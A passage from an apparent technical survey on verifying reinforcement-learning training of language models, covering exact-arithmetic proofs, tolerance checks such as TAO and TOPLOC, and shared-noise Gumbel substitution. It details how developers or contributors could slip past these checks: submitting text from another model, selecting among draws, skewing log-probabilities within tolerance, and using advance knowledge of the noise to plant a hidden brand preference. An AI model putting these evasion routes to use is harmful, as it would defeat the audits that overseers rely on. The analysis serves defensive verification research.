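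Even a rough substitute for the derivative doesn't bring back drift. The tokens are sampled from *F* itself, so their scores with respect to the logits still average to zero. The backward pass that turns these scores into a gradient for the weights is linear in the scores, and its other inputs depend only on the text before the sampled token. The average gradient is therefore also zero, apart from a small remainder that rounding in the backward pass can leave. However, a poor substitute can make the useful part of the gradient point the update in a worse direction.

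#### Updates smaller than the rounding step

Small weight updates can vanish in rounding. This is already a problem for fine-tuning proofs, and it is worse with 8-bit weights. If the weights in one column lie between −0.5 and 0.5, they move in steps of 1/256, about 2,000 times the size of a 0.000002 update. The trainer therefore has to keep a finer copy of the weights and derive the 8-bit version from it after every step. On average, about one weight in 2,000 would then move to a neighboring 8-bit value at each step.

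Sable's proof covers only the integer model, not the BF16 weights it came from. A proof of reinforcement learning would also have to cover the conversion between them. Otherwise, a developer could prove a correct update of the higher-precision weights and then sample from an unrelated 8-bit model.

#### Older weights in the sampler

Using the same arithmetic for sampling and training removes the numerical discrepancy but not the policy lag. A system that samples and trains at the same time therefore still needs a commitment to the older weights and a correction such as PPO's ratio *p*_θ/*p*_old. A shared *F* makes this correction easier to verify, because *p*_old, the probability under the older weights, is exactly the sampler's *q*. The sampling proof already establishes this value, so the developer can't misreport it. The relation must still specify which older version the sampler may use,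 since a developer with several saved versions could otherwise pick the one whose answers it preferred.

#### Cost and evidence

At 84.7 seconds per 4,096-token response, proving the sampling for one 512-response step of the VeXact run on Qwen3-30B-A3B would take about 12 hours on one GPU, or 11 minutes on 64 GPUs. Responses in that run could be up to five times that long, and proving the update would take additional time. Proving only a random sample of the steps, as *ReplayAudit* does with reruns, would take less time but would no longer guarantee every step.

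Sable also doesn't yet offer zero knowledge. Solberg estimates that a proof of this kind would reveal private weights after about 20,000 uses. With one proof per response, a training run of this size would pass that number after 39 steps. The weights change at every step, but too slightly to give much protection. The present system therefore suits open-weight models or an auditor who may see the weights.

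Sable's published evaluation covers proving time, verification and accuracy but includes no training run, and FlashProve is also a system for inference. The matched floating-point runs are evidence that models learn stably when sampler and trainer agree, but they used ordinary BF16 rather than 8-bit matrix products. A separate test would be needed to show how well a model learns from its own integer samples when the gradients are computed as if there were no rounding. That test should also compare the final integer model with the BF16 version of the same weights, because a developer who released the BF16 version would be giving users a model that had generated none of the training answers.

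## Accepting results within a stated tolerance

Making the sampler and the trainer compute the same function costs speed or accuracy. The developer can instead keep both programs and loosen the check, so that a rollout passes if the sampler's numbers lie close enough to those of a reference computation. Let *v* be the numbers that the sampler recorded while it generated response *y* to prompt *x*, let *F* be the reference computation with the committed weights θ, and let τ be the tolerance. The tolerance relation requires, for every recorded number *i*,

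$$|v_i - F_\theta(x, y)_i| \le \tau_i$$

With τ = 0, this is an exact check, which honest developers fail. A larger τ lets them pass, but it also lets through every false claim whose numbers stay within the tolerance.

### What to compare

Activations carry the most information about the model. The final hidden state, the vector that the network turns into logits, has thousands of entries for each token, and a different model is unlikely to reproduce them. But storing them all takes a lot of space.

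Logits are closer to the choice of token, but adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so two identical distributions can have very different logits. If every logit is within τ of the reference, each log-probability is within 2τ, because

$$\log p_a = z_a - \log \sum_b e^{z_b}$$

and each of the two terms can move by at most τ.

Each token has a single log-probability, which enters the importance weight directly, so a tolerance of 0.05 lets the weight be wrong by about 5%. The log-probability is weak evidence about which model ran, because almost any competent model assigns a value close to zero when the next token is nearly certain.

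### Worst-case bounds and calibrated thresholds

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that checks a model's individual operations, such as one matrix multiplication, and sets the tolerance for each operation in two ways.

One is a rounding bound. Each floating-point addition changes the result by at most a relative error *u*, which is 2⁻²⁴ in FP32. For a sum *s* of *n* numbers, the computed result ŝ satisfies

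$$|\hat{s} - s| \le \frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u}\sum_i |x_i|$$

For 4,096 numbers, the factor in front of the sum is about 0.00024. Errors from honest computation rarely come near this limit, because roundings up and down partly cancel. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, then with a probability of at least 99.93% the total error stays within a smaller bound, whose factor is about 4*u*√(*n* − 1), or 0.000015. TAO uses this bound in practice. It is 16 times tighter, but the 99.93% applies to each sum separately, so some of the millions of sums in one operation may exceed it.

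The other way is calibration. The researchers ran each model on 50 inputs and four types of GPU, and recorded how much each operation's outputs differed between every pair of GPUs. They summarized these errors by percentiles, took the largest value of each percentile over all inputs and pairs, and multiplied it by three as a safety margin. If an operation's largest median error in calibration was 0.000002, a later run passes that part of the check as long as its median error for that operation stays below 0.000006.

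For the language models, the calibrated errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the rounding bounds. A calibrated threshold therefore allows a cheater much smaller deviations, but it depends on the inputs and hardware used in the calibration. An honest run on a new GPU or kernel library can exceed the threshold, and the operator then has to recalibrate.

### How TAO settles a dispute

TAO applies optimistic verification in up to six steps:

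1. The model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operations, together with the thresholds.
2. A provider, called the proposer, runs the model on its own GPUs and posts a hash that covers the input, the output and the model. It also puts down a deposit.
3. Anyone with the weights can rerun the model during a fixed period. If nobody objects, the result becomes final.
4. If a challenger finds a difference beyond the calibrated thresholds, the proposer splits the computation into consecutive parts and publishes a hash of each part's inputs and outputs.
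5. The challenger reruns the parts and names the earliest one whose output is out of tolerance. The two sides repeat the splitting until one operation remains.
6. They now agree on the inputs of that operation. If the output lies outside the rounding bound, the proposer loses. If it lies inside, a small committee reruns the operation and votes on whether the output meets the calibrated thresholds.

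The models in the tests had 1,000 to 5,000 operations, so splitting in two at each round took 11 to 13 rounds. In tests on BERT-large, a text classifier, splitting into 12 or more parts took about three rounds. Over the whole dispute, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of running the model once. Without a dispute, the deterministic GPU settings that the protocol requires slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. A coordinator keeps the hashes and deadlines. The prototype used a program on an Ethereum test network for this, but a trusted server could do the same job.

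The deposit has to make cheating unprofitable. Suppose an honest run costs 10 units, a smaller model costs 4, and someone checks 5% of the results. Cheating saves 6 units, so the penalty must exceed 6/0.05 = 120 units. This reasoning applies to a provider that cheats to save computing, but a developer that wants to plant a hidden preference in a model may value the result far more than any deposit.

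Yao and colleagues also attacked their own thresholds. For each input, an optimizer searched for small changes to the intermediate results that would make the model pick a different token or class without exceeding a threshold. Under the strict worst-case bounds, up to 58.6% of the attacks on BERT-large succeeded, and up to 12.6% of those on Qwen3-8B. The tighter rounding bounds reduced the success rate on Qwen3-8B to at most 2.4%. No attack succeeded against calibrated thresholds, even when loosened threefold, and 1,000 honest runs raised no false alarms.

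The zero success rate offers limited reassurance because the attacks targeted randomly chosen tokens with logits far below the top token's. In the group with the smallest gaps on Qwen3-8B, the target was about 18 logits behind on average. The permitted changes reduced that gap by 0.77 logits at the calibrated thresholds and by 2.05 at three times those thresholds. Changes of that size would be enough to flip the top token when the runner-up is 0.1 behind, and Cooper and colleagues found such near-ties at about 1% of positions.

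The false-alarm result is also too weak for training data. With no failure in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and a batch holds millions of tokens. The tests ran in FP32, but samplers usually run in BF16. Yao and colleagues only sketch how to apply the protocol to a whole response, which would start with a search for the earliest wrong token. For a 5,000-token response, that search would add about 13 two-way rounds.

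### TOPLOC and the INTELLECT-2 run

An ordinary hash can't distinguish a rounding difference from a different model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante et al., 2025) uses a compact record of activations that still allows an approximate comparison. At every 32nd token, the sampler selects the 128 largest entries of the final hidden state, because rounding affects large entries least. In a test on 2,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B, the exponents of these entries matched between generation and checking 99.5% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all 4,096 entries.

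The sampler stores the coefficients of one polynomial that maps each of the 128 positions to its value. Each record takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full hidden states of 32 tokens.

A validator with the same weights reads the finished text in one pass and computes its own 128 largest entries. This is much faster than generating the text token by token. The validator rejects the text if any record breaks one of three limits:

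- More than 38 of the 128 exponents differ.
- Among entries whose exponents match, the fractions differ by more than 10 steps on average.
- The median difference exceeds 8 steps.

A BF16 fraction has 128 steps, so 10 steps amount to 4 to 8% of the value.

The researchers chose these limits after looking at errors in honest runs, where at most 28 exponents differed. When a provider secretly added an instruction to praise tacos to the prompt, at least 67 differed, and with a different model at least 125. All honest runs passed and all of these substitutions failed. But the researchers used the same measurements to set the limits and to calculate the error rate for honest runs, so the perfect score doesn't show how often the test would fail on new hardware or unusual prompts. Ong and colleagues warn that users could search for prompts that make an honest provider fail. They also found only a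 small margin between FP8 and BF16, and say that slight fine-tuning of the weights is much harder to detect.

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used TOPLOC in reinforcement learning of a model with 32 billion weights. Volunteers around the world sampled responses on their own GPUs with vLLM, while the company Prime Intellect ran the trainer and the validators. Recording the activations slowed sampling by about 1%. The validators checked a random subset of the submissions, usually within a minute, and a contributor whose file failed the check lost its deposit and its place in the run.

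TOPLOC has a gap that matters a great deal here. A contributor can write the text with a small, cheap model and then run the large model over it once to produce correct records. The activations show that the large model read the text, but not that it wrote it. INTELLECT-2 therefore added further checks:

- The probabilities that the large model gives to the chosen tokens must look like those of its own text, with most values near 1. Text from a smaller model has a second cluster near 0.
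- A response must end at the length limit or with a stop token whose probability is above 0.1, so that contributors can't save work by stopping early.
- A formula based on the contributor's address, the step and the number of earlier submissions determines the problems, so contributors can't pick easy ones.
- Rewards and other reported numbers must lie within set bounds.

These checks catch crude cheating, but a contributor can still select among several draws because the formula fixes the problem and not the answer. All of the large model's probabilities will look normal. The stop-token rule can also reject honest work, since at temperature 1 a model that gives the stop token a probability of 0.05 should stop there one time in 20.

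### Sketches for every token

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) is mainly about PULSE, a method for reducing the data sent in weight updates, but it also describes a similar check in grail, a training network with anonymous samplers. The sampler takes the 32 largest entries of each token's hidden state, rounds them on a logarithmic scale and condenses them into a 4-byte sketch. Validators recompute the sketches and allow a tolerance that adapts to differences between GPUs.

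Miahi and Belilovsky put the security of the sketches at about 148 bits. That figure can't describe a single token, because a 4-byte sketch has only 32 bits, and each additional value the tolerance accepts makes a sketch easier to guess. More importantly, bits of security measure how hard it is to guess a sketch without running the model, so the figure doesn't apply to a cheater who runs the model over text from elsewhere.

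They also say that the check stops samplers from using outdated weights. This is difficult to achieve with a tolerance, because their own measurements show that around 99% of a model's BF16 weights stay exactly the same from one training step to the next. More than 98% are still the same after eight steps, the most that grail takes before sending samplers new weights. A model one version old therefore produces nearly the same activations as the current one, and a tolerance wide enough for different GPUs may well accept both.

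### Proofs and statistical tests

None of these systems gives a cryptographic proof that a rollout meets the tolerance relation. They use hashes or compact records to commit the sampler to its claim, but a party that holds the weights has to rerun the model to check that claim.

| System | Numbers compared | Who checks | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAO | Output of each operation | Challengers with the weights, then a committee | Rerun with deposits at stake, and a verifiable proof for one operation when the rounding bound decides |
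| TOPLOC in INTELLECT-2 | 128 activations at every 32nd token | Validators that the trainer trusts | Statistical test with calibrated limits |
| grail | Sketch of 32 activations for every token | Validators with the weights | Statistical test with adaptive limits |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | New weights after an update | Anyone, without the weights | Cryptographic proof with a tolerance |

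The tolerance in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* applies to the update, but a developer could also prove a tolerance relation for sampling. The proof would evaluate an integer model on the response and use range checks to show that each reported log-probability is within τ of the integer model's. Solberg's times for Sable suggest that this proof would take roughly a minute and a half for a 4,096-token response.

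The tolerance would then have to cover the difference between the integer model and the BF16 sampler. Yoon and colleagues measured divergences for 16-bit integer models that correspond to typical errors of about 0.07 to 0.17 nats per token, two to four times the typical gap between vLLM and FSDP. Removing the need to trust a validator therefore requires a looser tolerance.

### Small errors over a long response

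Suppose the relation lets each reported log-probability differ from the reference by 0.01. Over 5,000 tokens, errors in the same direction add up to

$$5{,}000 \times 0.01 = 50 \text{ nats}, \qquad e^{50} \approx 5 \times 10^{21}$$

A developer could therefore report a probability for the whole response that is wrong by this factor, and every token would still pass the check. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, leaving a total error of about 0.7 nats, but the relation being proved must also guard against a developer who chooses the sign of each error.

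The danger is smaller if the developer must draw each token at random from its own distribution. If two distributions differ by at most 0.01 in log-probability on every token in the vocabulary, the log ratio of the drawn tokens averages at most about 0.01²/2 = 0.00005 nats. Over 5,000 tokens, that adds up to at most about 0.25 nats on average, instead of 50 nats. But the tolerance relation doesn't enforce random draws, so a developer who chooses the text can still get the full factor.

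A limit of 0.01 would also reject honest developers. The typical error between vLLM and FSDP is about 0.04 nats, and the largest in a batch can come close to 1 nat. A limit of 1 nat on every token would accept all of these batches but permit a total error of 5,000 nats.

A limit on the sum works better. Honestly generated 5,000-token responses differ by about 4 nats in total, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 if the errors are independent. A limit of 15 nats would pass nearly all of them and cap the factor at about 3 million, which is still large but far below e⁵⁰.

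### Near-ties and other false claims

An error within the tolerance can also change the text. Suppose the reference gives token A a logit of 5.000 and token B a logit of 4.995, and the tolerance is 0.01. A sampler that always takes the top token may report 4.995 for A and 5.003 for B, both within the tolerance, and choose B instead of A. The same can happen with random sampling from a fixed seed.

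Yao and colleagues suggest a rule for near-ties that everyone commits to in advance, such as taking the token that comes earlier in the vocabulary. Honest GPUs can still disagree near the rule's threshold. If a near-tie means a gap below 0.1, one honest GPU may compute a gap of 0.0999 and another 0.1001, so only the first applies the rule. A checker could accept either token near the threshold, but a dishonest developer could then choose between them.

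An accepted activation check therefore means that someone ran a model close to the committed one over this text. These claims can be false and still pass:

- The model wrote the text. A person, another model or a selection among many draws may have produced it.
- The sampler held the current weights. It may have held slightly older or slightly altered ones.
- The sampler used the declared number format. Another format may stay within the limits, as FP8 could in some of TOPLOC's settings.
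- The arithmetic determined each token. At a near-tie, the developer may have picked it.

If the check covers log-probabilities, the reported probability can also be wrong by up to the tolerance. A tighter tolerance helps with all of these except the first, which requires control over the randomness in sampling.

### Whether the trainer's corrections absorb the rest

A defender of tolerances can reply that the trainer already corrects for differences between *p* and *q*, so whatever passes the check does no harm. The mathematics supports a limited version of this. Let the sampler draw from *q̃* but report *q*, with every log-probability within τ of the truth. The weighted average of a quantity *f* becomes

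$$\sum_v \tilde{q}_v\,\frac{p_v}{q_v}\,f_v = \sum_v p_v\,\frac{\tilde{q}_v}{q_v}\,f_v$$

Each term is off by a factor between e^−τ and e^τ. For τ = 0.01, the error is at most about 1% of the average size of the terms. But the terms of a policy gradient largely cancel, so 1% of their size can be a large share of their sum, and when the advantage is constant, the whole update is drift.

The formula also assumes that the sampler drew the tokens from *q̃*. If the developer wrote the text or picked it from many draws, the ratio *p*/*q* does not reflect that choice, so no correction of this kind can remove its effect.

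Experiments support the reply only for honest errors. Marek, Ryabinin and others kept training stable with quantized samplers that were much further from the trainer than ordinary vLLM, but those samplers drew from the distributions they reported, and nobody steered the errors. INTELLECT-2 doesn't test the reply, because Jaghouar and colleagues found vLLM's log-probabilities numerically unstable and had the trainer recompute them with its own weights at the start of each update. The sampler's probability never entered the ratio, so the correction couldn't absorb an error in it.

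Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Train What You Deploy*, come closer to connecting a tolerance to a training rule. They train a coding agent and assume that each reported log-probability lies within a declared radius of the true value. From this they compute the range of possible distances between the sampler's and the trainer's distributions. The trainer keeps a token's gradient only if the upper end of the range is below a limit, or if the update certainly moves the trainer's probability for that token back toward the sampler's. They prove that no error within the radius can make the rule keep an update that moves this probability further from the sampler's when the true distance is over the limit.

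That guarantee covers which tokens the trainer uses. It doesn't establish that training reaches the same result as with exact values. In the experiments, a 5-billion-weight model solved 37 of 100 test tasks when trained with the new rule and 34 with the standard rule. A 10-billion-weight model solved 44 with the new rule and 41 with the standard one. Each comparison used one seed, so the three-task differences could be due to chance. The new rule also changed other parts of the update, and the experiments didn't test a sampler designed to exploit the radius.

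Li and colleagues set the radius to 0.05 because earlier runs had shown deviations of up to 0.0242. They caution that the observed shift between the sampler's and the trainer's policies is not a numerical error radius, and that without a formal bound on the software, the guarantee holds only if the declared radius is correct. This applies to every calibrated threshold, since later errors can exceed the largest one seen so far. In the vLLM runs of the VeXact experiments, single tokens were off by nearly 1 nat, about 20 times the 0.05 radius. A formal bound would remove this uncertainty, but TAO's rounding bounds for single operations in a language model are 100 to 1,000 times larger than the errors that occur, and a bound for the whole network would be looser still.

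## Fixing the sampling noise in advance and training on the trainer's own choice

A tolerance check can't show that a model wrote a text, because whoever submits the text also controls the random draws. Another replacement for the textbook relation removes that control by having a coordinator fix the random numbers for every position of every response before anyone samples, and the sampler must use them to draw its tokens. The trainer then computes which token its own model would have drawn at each position with the same numbers, and uses that token in the gradient even where the sampler chose a different one. Fanucci and El Hassani call this training method Gumbel substitution.

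### The Gumbel-max trick

The method needs a sampling rule that both programs can apply separately. Give every token *v* in the vocabulary its own random number *U*_v between 0 and 1, and convert it into a noise value:

$$G_v = -\ln(-\ln U_v), \qquad v^* = \arg\max_v\,(z_v + G_v)$$

The rule adds the noise to the logits and picks the token with the highest total. The pick is an exact sample from the softmax distribution when the noise is random, but once the noise is fixed, the logits alone determine the pick.

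To see why, replace each logit with log *p*_v, which shifts all logits by the same amount and leaves the pick unchanged. The highest total then belongs to the token with the smallest value of −ln(*U*_v)/*p*_v. This value behaves like the waiting time of an alarm clock that rings at rate *p*_v, so the chance that it is still silent at time *t* is e^(−*p*_v *t*). Token *v* wins if its clock rings before all the others:

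$$\Pr[v^* = v] = \int_0^\infty p_v\, e^{-p_v t} \prod_{u \neq v} e^{-p_u t}\, dt = p_v \int_0^\infty e^{-t}\, dt = p_v$$

The second step works because the probabilities add up to 1.

In the earlier example with three tokens X, Y and Z, the sampler's probabilities are *q* = (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) and the trainer's are *p* = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10).

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number *U* | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
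| Noise *G* | −0.19 | 0.37 | 2.25 |
| Sampler's total, log *q* + *G* | −0.54 | −0.91 | −1.66 |
| Trainer's total, log *p* + *G* | −0.70 | −0.84 | −0.05 |

With this noise, the sampler picks X and the trainer picks Z. vLLM and most other modern engines already sample this way because it is efficient on GPUs, so a developer only has to control the source of the noise.

### Checking tokens against shared noise

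*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) uses shared noise to check inference providers. The provider samples with a seed that the verifier knows. The verifier reads the finished text in one pass, adds the same noise to its own logits and measures how far the noisy score of the provider's token is below that of the verifier's own pick. In the example, X scores 0.64 below Z. When both choose the same token, the gap is zero. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs.

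In tests on three models, honest providers running vLLM chose the verifier's token at 97 to 100% of positions, even on another type of GPU. Providers using 4-bit weights matched at 92 to 93% of positions. With the wrong seed, the match rate was 76 to 85%, depending on the model. The rate stays that high because one token is nearly certain at many positions, and almost any seed selects it.

The wrong-seed test matters for reinforcement learning because a developer who secretly redraws a response is using the wrong seed. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 100 tokens were enough to separate this case from honest runs almost perfectly. Subtler changes took more tokens to detect, up to several thousand for an attention cache in FP8. Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was hard to detect on that model with any number of tokens tested, because honest runs on different GPUs already varied too much.

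Unlike TOPLOC's activation records, a shared-noise check can detect text that another model wrote, because that text would not follow the noise. But Karvonen and colleagues only verify the tokens, so training on accepted tokens is still subject to the drift toward the sampler's distribution.

### From the sampler's token to the trainer's

Fanucci and El Hassani use the noise for both checking and training. On their open network, Reliquary, a coordinator pays the operators for each matching token.

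1. For each new version of the weights, the coordinator draws a secret and publishes a hash of it. It reveals the secret once that version is more than 16 versions old, and operators can then no longer request prompts for it.
2. An operator requests a prompt and receives a value hashed from the secret, the task, the prompt and the weight version. The operator's identity doesn't enter the hash, so two operators with the same prompt and version get the same noise.
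3. A further hash with the response's number and the position gives one random number per position. A fixed formula expands it into a noise value for every token in the vocabulary, with identical bits on the three types of GPU tested and on an ordinary processor.
4. The operator's engine picks the token *y*_t with the highest total and sends only the tokens.
5. The trainer runs its latest weights over the text and computes its own pick *v\**_t at each position.

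The loss for a batch of *N* tokens is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_i A_i \sum_t \log p_\theta(v^*_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})$$

where *h* is the prompt plus the sampler's own tokens before position *t*. Where the two picks agree, this is ordinary REINFORCE. Where they differ, as in the example, the trainer adjusts the probability of Z although the text continues with X. The sampler's *q* appears nowhere in the formula, so an operator can't influence the update by misreporting it.

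### Why the drift cancels

Suppose the sampler chose the text before position *t* without using the noise for position *t*. The trainer's pick is then an exact sample from *p* given that text. As with any sample from *p*, a constant advantage *c* gives an average update of zero, so no drift remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(v^* \mid h)\big] = c \sum_v p_v\, \nabla_\theta \log p_v = 0$$

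This holds however far *q* is from *p* and however old the sampler's weights are.

The proof doesn't depend on the Gumbel rule. The cumulative rule, which compares one random number with running totals of the probabilities, also gives an exact sample from *p*. The choice of rule affects how often the two programs disagree.

### How often the two picks differ

The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. For *p* and *q* it is

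$$\mathrm{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10 + 0.02 + 0.08) = 0.10$$

The two programs can agree on a token at most as often as the smaller of its two probabilities. That allows agreement in at most 0.60 + 0.28 + 0.02 = 90% of draws, so they disagree in at least 10%. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, prove an upper limit for the Gumbel rule:

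$$\mathrm{TV} \le \Pr[v^* \neq y] \le \frac{2\,\mathrm{TV}}{1 + \mathrm{TV}} = \frac{0.20}{1.10} = 0.182$$

Their exact formula gives 11.9% for this example. They also show that for some pairs of distributions with a distance of 0.10, no rule can get below 18.2% if the two sides share only random numbers. Moulton and Jiang (2018) prove in *Maximally Consistent Sampling and the Jaccard Index of Probability Distributions* that any rule that beats this one on some pair of distributions must do worse on another pair that is at least as similar.

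The cumulative rule has no such limit, because its result depends on the order of the vocabulary. It disagrees in 18% of draws here when the order is X, Y, Z, and in 10% when it is Y, X, Z. In a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, tiny differences on unlikely tokens add up and shift the interval of every later token. Fanucci and El Hassani measured a distance of 0.0122 between an honest BF16 sampler and their trainer. The Gumbel rule disagreed at 1.55% of positions and the cumulative rule at 3.73%, well above the 2.41% that the Gumbel limit would allow.

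The order also affects which token the trainer would have drawn. When the sampler picks X and the trainer disagrees, the trainer always draws Y under the order X, Y, Z, but draws Z four times out of five under the order Y, X, Z. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that data can't determine what would have been drawn, because different rules can produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. The trainer's own choice is therefore partly a convention. The drift proof needs only the pick's distribution, but which token gets credit for a reward depends on the convention.

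### Results from the network's own operators

Fanucci and El Hassani belong to Reliquary, the network on which they ran the method, so all the results below are self-reported. They have published the code.

The match rate in the table is the share of uncertain positions where the sampler and the trainer chose the same token. A position counts as uncertain if no token has a probability of 0.99 or more.

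| Sampler | Match rate |
|---|---|
| BF16 weights, output layer in FP32 | 0.994 |
| BF16 throughout | 0.986 |
| Attention cache in FP8 | 0.985 |
| FP8 weights | 0.963–0.970 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.854–0.856 |

The match rate differed by at most 0.0006 across five types of GPU using the same number format. Old weights lowered it more. In a replay of recorded responses, it fell from 0.987 with current weights to 0.949 with weights eight steps old. Even two vLLM runs on the same card matched at only about 0.996 of these positions, because vLLM's results depend on the batch.

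In the main run, Fanucci and El Hassani trained a 9-billion-weight model for 158 steps on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 operator accounts. The overall match rate was 0.979, and the trainer replaced 1.21% of all tokens. The disagreement bounds imply that the average distance between the operators' distributions and the trainer's was between about 0.6% and 1.2%. The model improved on all eight test sets. Its score rose from 17.3% to 43.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, and from 64.8% to 68.1% on a set of graduate-level science questions.

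These gains show that a model can learn this way, but they don't show that substitution helped, because no comparison run left it out. The learning rate was also low enough that the main run might not have collapsed even without substitution. In a laboratory test at the same rate, uncorrected training didn't collapse until step 184, and the main run ended before that.

The comparisons that test substitution used a 2-billion-weight model on school math problems. Under "strong" mismatch, random changes to the sampler's weights reduce the match rate to 0.90, and the weights are also four steps old. The table gives the average reward over the last 20 steps. The last column shows results for score centering combined with masked importance weights, which require the sampler's true *q*.

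| Mismatch and learning rate | Uncorrected | Substitution | Correction with true *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, 0.000005, two seeds | 0.001, 0.000 | 0.824, 0.805 | 0.844, 0.824 |
| Strong, 0.000002, 120 steps | 0.791 | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| Strong, 0.000002, long run | 0.184 | 0.779 | – |
| FP8 sampler with old weights, 0.000002, 120 steps | 0.816 | 0.765 | – |

At the higher learning rate, uncorrected training collapsed at steps 41 and 44, while substitution stayed stable and came close to the correction that has access to *q*. In the second row, uncorrected training was ahead after 120 steps, but the longer run collapsed.

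In the last row, which is the most realistic test, substitution with the FP8 sampler earned about 0.05 less reward than uncorrected training. Uncorrected training might have collapsed later, but it showed no warning sign by step 120. It also did better than a run without any mismatch, which reached 0.778, so part of the 0.05 could be chance.

### What still comes from the sampler

The trainer chooses each target, but the surrounding text and the reward still come from the sampler. In the example, if the response with X is correct, the trainer makes Z more probable, although nobody knows whether Z would have led to a correct answer. This error is zero when both tokens are equally good.

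To estimate the difference in value between the two tokens, Fanucci and El Hassani generated 8 to 16 continuations from each token at 1,000 positions where the two picks differed. The average difference was 0.096, compared with 0.103 at similar positions where the picks agreed. Disagreements therefore don't seem to fall on unusually important tokens, at least in math. The test is a poor measure of the size of the error, because a dozen continuations per token can produce differences of 0.1 by chance.

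Another residual arises because the trainer computes the pick with an FP32 output layer but takes the gradient through a BF16 one. "The trainer's distribution" therefore again means two slightly different distributions, whose absolute differences sum to 0.0098 per position on average. In the laboratory, the corresponding drift without any correction was 0.0152 with an honest BF16 sampler and 0.0057 with an FP32 output layer on both sides. The comparison is rough because the models and texts differ, but the deployed method may remove less drift for honest samplers than the proof suggests. Using the same output layer for the pick and the gradient would remove this residual.

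The trainer also drops responses whose match rate is below 0.90, those with a token more than 8 nats behind the trainer's pick, and those whose final stop token is too far behind. All three conditions depend on the noise, so although the drift averages to zero over all responses, it may not do so over the ones that remain. These conditions excluded 1.46% of responses in the main run, and a rule for whole groups excluded up to another 1.0%. Fanucci and El Hassani give a formula that bounds the resulting drift, but they didn't measure it.

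Another gap is that operators know the noise for the whole response before they write it, so they could choose an early token because of what the later noise will produce. This breaks the assumption behind the drift proof. An operator could also withhold a finished group after seeing it, but would lose the payment. *VeriLLM* (2025), a scheme for checking inference, avoids a similar problem by generating its public seed only after every participant has committed to its results. The same approach here would require revealing the noise for each token only after the sampler commits to the text before it, so a 5,000-token response would need 5,000 exchanges with the coordinator.

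### A relation with one model

The paper offers no cryptographic proof, and its protocol trusts the trainer and the coordinator. But its loss suggests a relation. Let *F* be an exactly defined model, such as an integer model, and let the seed come from a public source after the developer has committed to θ. The relation requires

$$v^*_t = \arg\max_v\big(F_\theta(h_t)_v + G_v(\text{seed}, t)\big), \qquad (\theta', o') = \mathrm{Update}(F_\theta,\ o,\ y,\ v^*,\ r)$$

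where *y* is the sampler's text, *r* its reward and *o* the optimizer's averages. The pick and the update both use *F*, with one commitment to the weights. The sampler's arithmetic drops out entirely, including its kernels, batch sizes, number format and the age of its weights. If the sampler picks X and *F* picks Z, the honest developer trains on Z and the proof still passes. Fast vLLM in BF16 could therefore generate the text, whereas Sable requires the server to run the integer model.

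The proof needs only one evaluation of *F* per response because, as Solberg points out, a deterministic model that reads from left to right gives the same logits on a finished text as it did while generating it. The extra work is comparing tokens. For 4,096 positions and 152,000 tokens, the proof has to show that about 620 million totals don't exceed the winning ones. The cumulative rule needs only one random number per position and would keep the drift at zero, but the trainer would replace more than twice as many tokens.

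#### Why the text must follow the noise

As written, the relation lets the developer submit any text. In the earlier brand example, the developer submitted two correct answers that named a brand and two wrong ones that didn't. Substitution removes the push toward the brand if the developer chose these answers without looking at the noise. At the critical position, the trainer's pick is the brand half the time whether or not the answer is correct, so the average update is zero. But a developer who knows the noise can compute the pick in advance, then supply correct answers where the pick is the brand and wrong answers where it isn't. All four responses then push toward the brand, as before.

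Hiding the noise until the developer has committed to the text would prevent this, but it would also prevent learning. The trainer's picks would be unrelated to the text, and therefore to its reward, so the average update would be zero everywhere. The sampler needs the noise for each token as it writes it, because the learning signal comes from the agreement between its tokens and the trainer's picks.

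The relation therefore also needs a minimum match rate, so that the text has to follow the noise. This leaves the developer much less choice over which responses to submit. If the number of responses per prompt is fixed, the developer can no longer draw 11 answers and submit the best 4, because the extra draws would use the wrong noise.

The developer still has some freedom. About half of all positions in the network's data are uncertain, so a minimum of 0.90 leaves roughly 250 free tokens in a 5,000-token response, while honest BF16 sampling would use about 35. The developer can also rerun the same engine, which can produce several acceptable texts from the same noise even when run honestly. When Fanucci and El Hassani regenerated one response 128 times, only 67 results were identical.

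#### The gap between the sampler and an integer model

A minimum match rate can also reject honest developers, especially if *F* is an integer model. The total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. For the 16-bit integer models that Yoon and colleagues compared with their BF16 originals, that limit is 3.7 to 8.7%. By the bound for the Gumbel rule, the two picks would then differ at no more than 7 to 16% of positions. The true rate could be much lower, but if it were near 16%, many honest responses would have match rates below 0.90 and fail.

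A lower minimum would admit these responses and give a dishonest developer more free tokens. It would also require replacing more tokens, and substitution fell behind in the FP8 test, where the match rate was about 0.94 to 0.96. Nobody has reported training with an ordinary GPU sampler and an integer model as the trainer, so we don't know whether learning would suffer.
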